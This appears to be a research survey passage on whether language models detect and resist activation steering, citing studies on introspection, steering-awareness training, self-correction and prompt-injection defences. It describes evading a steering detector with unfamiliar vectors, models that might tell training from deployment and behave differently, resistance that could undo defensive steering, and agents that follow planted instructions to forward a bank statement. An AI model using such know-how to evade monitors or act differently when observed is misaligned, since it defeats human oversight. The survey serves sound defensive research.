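Anyone who already runs large models should have enough compute to set up CounterSteer. For Llama-3.1-8B, Russinovich completed everything from recording hidden states to the AgentDojo test in about 8.6 hours on a few GPUs, and spent most of that time on testing rather than fitting. But installing CounterSteer requires white-box access to the serving system, so customers of a closed model would have to rely on the provider to do it.

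## Whether a model can detect and resist changes to its activations

CounterSteer edits the hidden states of every tool result, and the prompt doesn't mention the edit. The same is true when a malicious plugin steers a model, or when a researcher steers one to test whether its refusals hold. A model that could detect such edits might resist the plugin, but it might also undo CounterSteer's defence or behave differently during the researcher's test.

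Some models can detect changes to their activations without being trained to. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added the vector for a concept to the hidden states of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The most capable models detected and named about 20% of the concepts with almost no false alarms, according to *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026). When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness.

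### Training models to report a vector

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) made detection far more reliable by fine-tuning seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To get the vector for a concept such as "love", they took the hidden state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about love" and subtracted the average hidden state for 152 everyday words, such as "table" and "lamp". They added the vector at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

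Half of the training examples for detection contained a concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a concept other than the injected one. An eighth contained a random vector of the same length as a concept vector, and the last eighth contained no vector. In these last two groups, the correct answer was that there was no injected thought.

After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not been trained on and named 71.2% of them. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% after training. No model raised a false alarm in the main test, which had 125 trials without a vector. That result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. When Rivera and Africa varied the position of the injected token in Gemma 2 9B, the model raised false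 alarms in 4% to 6% of trials without a vector.

### When a vector stands out

Hidden states vary from prompt to prompt, and much more in some directions than in others. A vector stands out if it is long compared with the ordinary variation in its own direction. Rivera and Africa express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here α is the dose, v is the steering vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which the states already vary a lot.

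Suppose a hidden state has two entries that vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally long, but at a dose of 1 the first has an SNR of 2/4 = 0.5 and the second has an SNR of 2/0.5 = 4. If we set a detector for each vector to raise false alarms on 1% of clean prompts, the detectors will catch the first vector about 3% of the time and the second about 95% of the time.

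The formula also predicts that detection will rise steeply with the dose. Halving the dose of (0, 2) cuts its SNR to 2 and its detection rate to 37%. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a dose of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The agreement is only rough. A curve fitted to the rates at doses of 1 and 2 would give a detection rate of 29% at 0.5 and a false alarm rate of about 10%, but both measured rates were zero.

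This ratio describes a detector tuned to a known vector. A detector tuned to (2, 0) would detect that vector 95% of the time at a dose of 8, but one tuned to (0, 2) measures only the second entry, so it misses (2, 0) at any dose.

The trained Gemma model failed in this way. Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by other methods and gave them all the same length. Four methods produced vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.94 to the difference-in-means vectors used in training, and the model detected 89% to 96% of them. Principal component analysis and two related methods produced vectors with a similarity below 0.3, and the model detected 1% to 9% of them. No method gave a similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so the similarity at which detection starts to fail is unknown.

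An attacker could therefore evade this detector by building a vector in an unfamiliar way. Le and Le's persona experiments showed that vectors from principal component analysis can still steer models. Text can also make a vector harder to detect. Gemma's detection rate at a dose of 2 fell to 70% when the system prompt discussed a different concept from the injected one.

### Easier to steer after training

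To test whether detecting a change helps a model resist it, Rivera and Africa asked five of the models 150 factual questions while adding a vector for a particular wrong answer to their activations. The steering columns below show how often the models gave that wrong answer, averaged over six doses.

| Model | Vectors detected after training | Steered to wrong answer, original | Steered to wrong answer, trained |
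|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every trained model was easier to steer than the original, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. The first is that reporting a vector and resisting it depend on different computations. In the trained Gemma model, the changes caused by different concept vectors gradually turn towards one shared direction over the layers after the injection. That direction makes the model answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but the model does not use it to cancel the vector's effect on other answers. When the researchers added the expected final change directly at layer 41, the model reported an injection as readily as after ordinary steering. Adding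 the original concept vector at that layer did not have this effect.

Their second explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school arithmetic. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

The results fit the second explanation at least as well as the idea that detection itself makes models vulnerable. Qwen 2.5 7B became a good detector but only slightly easier to steer, while DeepSeek 7B became a mediocre detector and much easier to steer. The scoring also makes the original models look more resistant than they are, because it counts a garbled answer as a failure to steer. At the highest dose, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more opportunities to give the wrong answer.

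The confound is clearest in a test with 100 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 32B and a vector that promotes compliance:

| Dose | Original model complies | Trained model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

At the highest dose, the trained model's compliance rate is 36 percentage points above the original's, but it was already 22 points above before any steering. The steering itself may have had no more effect on the trained model than on the original. In the boundary model used earlier for jailbreak templates, the original's rise from 1% to 19% takes a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, while the trained model's rise from 23% to 55% takes only 0.9. This comparison is rough because the 1% figure is a single request out of 100.

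A fairer test would include a control model fine-tuned for as long on examples unrelated to steering. Without one, the study shows that learning to report a vector does not make a model resistant to steering, but leaves open whether it makes the model more vulnerable. Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite injected vectors. Latent adversarial training already does something similar, but it gave little protection against steering in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

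### Finding noise in a sentence

Fornasiere and colleagues tested eight models without training them for the task. They showed each model two sentences, labelled A and B, perturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence was perturbed. The perturbation was either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero and scales up the rest. At suitable strengths, every model chose correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

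The researchers ruled out several less interesting explanations:

- **The disturbance attracts any answer.** They disturbed one of two sentences and asked a question such as which one was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would have scored 50%. At the strengths used in the later tests, the models scored at least 95%.
- **The disturbance makes a sentence look improbable.** For most models, simply choosing the less probable sentence could not explain the results.
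- **The disturbance makes the model say "yes".** They showed a single sentence and asked whether anyone had perturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time, while at the highest noise level most did so at least 95.9% of the time. When the question was instead something like whether an English sentence was in French, no model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time.

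Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did poorly on the harder, single-sentence test. Olmo could locate a disturbance almost perfectly when it had two sentences to compare, but rarely reported one when given a single sentence. A general bias towards "yes" also cannot raise the score when the model must choose between two sentences. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses such localisation tasks to train small models to detect changes in their own activations.

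Two Qwen models could to some extent tell dropout from noise. Given the options "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly labelled noise "jitter" up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced a similar pattern. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that developers use dropout in training, so a model that recognises it might tell training from deployment and behave differently in each.

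These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Rivera and Africa, whose trained Gemma model answered that there was no injection for 94% of random vectors. The model had been trained to give that answer, so the 94% measures how well it learned the rule, not whether it can register noise. The disturbances also differed, with Rivera and Africa adding one random vector at one token and one layer, and Fornasiere and colleagues disturbing every token of a sentence, normally at every layer. Finally, a model could reasonably answer that noise is a perturbation but not an injected thought.

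Detection without special training seems to depend less on particular directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found features in Gemma3-27B that respond to changes in many directions and suppress other features that make the model answer "no" by default. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two very large models, which often detected an injected concept without identifying it. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named at most 14% of the concepts, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

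Models' reports of changes to their activations depend heavily on training and wording, so a denial is weak evidence that a model has registered nothing. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), by contrast, an artificial pain state changed a model's behaviour, but asking about it in various ways produced almost no more reports than in matched controls.

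### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model can sometimes recover from steering without being asked to look for a vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday subjects while steering every token of the answer with an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on.

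Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% of all trials its last attempt was better than its first. Each of the four smaller models recovered successfully in less than 1% of trials. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed an answer that drifted back to the subject without comment.

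To look for the cause, McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero cut restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of trials, and successful recoveries by 27%, from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. The identified features therefore contribute to recovery, but most restarts still happened without them.

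These restarts do not require the model to detect the vector, because off-topic text in its answer can be enough to trigger them. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings of steered answers to the same model without steering, as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. Under steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts improved the answer.

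The model then stays on the subject while the steering continues, which is harder to explain. When the researchers scored the relevance of its steered text, the average was 8.7 with nothing before the text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a correction. On-topic text therefore helps the model resist, but a correction helps more. The words of the correction may remind the model of the task more strongly, or the model may be counteracting the vector in some other way.

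Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject after going off-topic raised restarts to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. As with training for steering awareness, the model learned to flag problems but did not get better at correcting them.

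McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance could interfere with defensive steering, because a model cannot distinguish a helpful vector from a hostile one. The risk probably depends on which tokens the defender steers. CounterSteer does not steer the answer's tokens, so it should rarely produce the kind of irrelevant text that triggers a restart. ARGUS does steer them, so its risk may be higher. No published study appears to have tested whether models recover from either defence.

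### Injected text leaves no edit to find

An email with a planted instruction produces hidden states in the ordinary way, so a detector of outside edits has nothing to find. The theory behind steering awareness makes this explicit. The ideal detector for a known vector v computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h' − μ(x))

where h' is the observed hidden state and μ(x) is the state to expect from the prompt x. Steering shifts h' away from μ(x) by αv. A planted instruction is part of x, so its effect is already included in μ(x) and the subtraction removes it.

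A model with perfect steering awareness would therefore be correct to report no steering when it read the fake invoice in the email example. If CounterSteer were running, the only edit the model could report would be the operator's defence. External probes such as TaskTracker avoid this problem because they look for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task, and text can cause that drift.

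Tests with odd but harmless text support this reasoning. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the experiment with an unexpected concept word, such as "Bread", but added no vector. Neither of the two models they tested reported an injected thought.

Ordinary content can make a model's reports about its activations less reliable. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B detected 44.7% of injected concepts when looking at a blank grey image, but only 15.3% when the image showed an unrelated object. When the prompt was worded differently and nothing was injected, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog. An assistant that reads a full mailbox could also miss injected concepts and report ones that weren't there, and its false alarms would not indicate whether an email was hostile.

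No published study appears to have tested whether training a model to detect steering changes its resistance to prompt injection. The closest experiment concerns prefilling attacks, which dictate how a model's answer begins. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used this attack on ten open models and then asked each one, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the attack had changed whether the model refused, an average of 25.3% of replies described the answer as intended.

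The models seem to recognise prefilled answers largely by their harmfulness. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models, the models' replies about prefilled and natural answers became almost the same. Two Qwen models that had recognised many of the harmful prefills hardly distinguished harmless but irrelevant prefills from their own answers, although two Gemma models still did. A signal based on harmfulness would be little help when a prompt injection makes an assistant do something that looks harmless, such as forwarding a bank statement.

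Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned nine models to answer the question correctly. Recognition improved in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement did not carry over to a similar question, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The prefilling attack also became more successful on most models, by as much as 28.6 points on Gemma-3-27B. This is the same pattern as in *Steering Awareness*, but here the attack uses only text. The researchers suggest that the training altered weights the model also uses to continue a prefilled answer.

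Self-correction could more plausibly help, because restarts depend on text and not on an outside edit to the activations. An assistant that began to follow a planted instruction might read its own output and return to the user's task. But the steered answers that triggered restarts were obviously irrelevant, whereas an email sent to a slightly wrong address looks like ordinary work. A restart would also come too late if the assistant had already sent the email.

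Agents that follow injections rarely object first. According to *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), an agent based on Qwen-2.5-14B expressed clear resistance before complying in only 6.2% of cases, although its internal states showed unusually high uncertainty. An objection may also have no effect. Dong and colleagues examined 108 failures in which AGRI had detected an injection and inserted its warning. They repeatedly found that the model correctly separated the user's request from the untrusted content in its reasoning, but ignored the distinction in its next tool call.

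The timing of a model's report also matters. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning agents decide whether to follow an injection while they reason, not when they read it. A model asked right after reading the invoice might truthfully say that it did not intend to forward the bank statement, then forward it after a few hundred words of reasoning.
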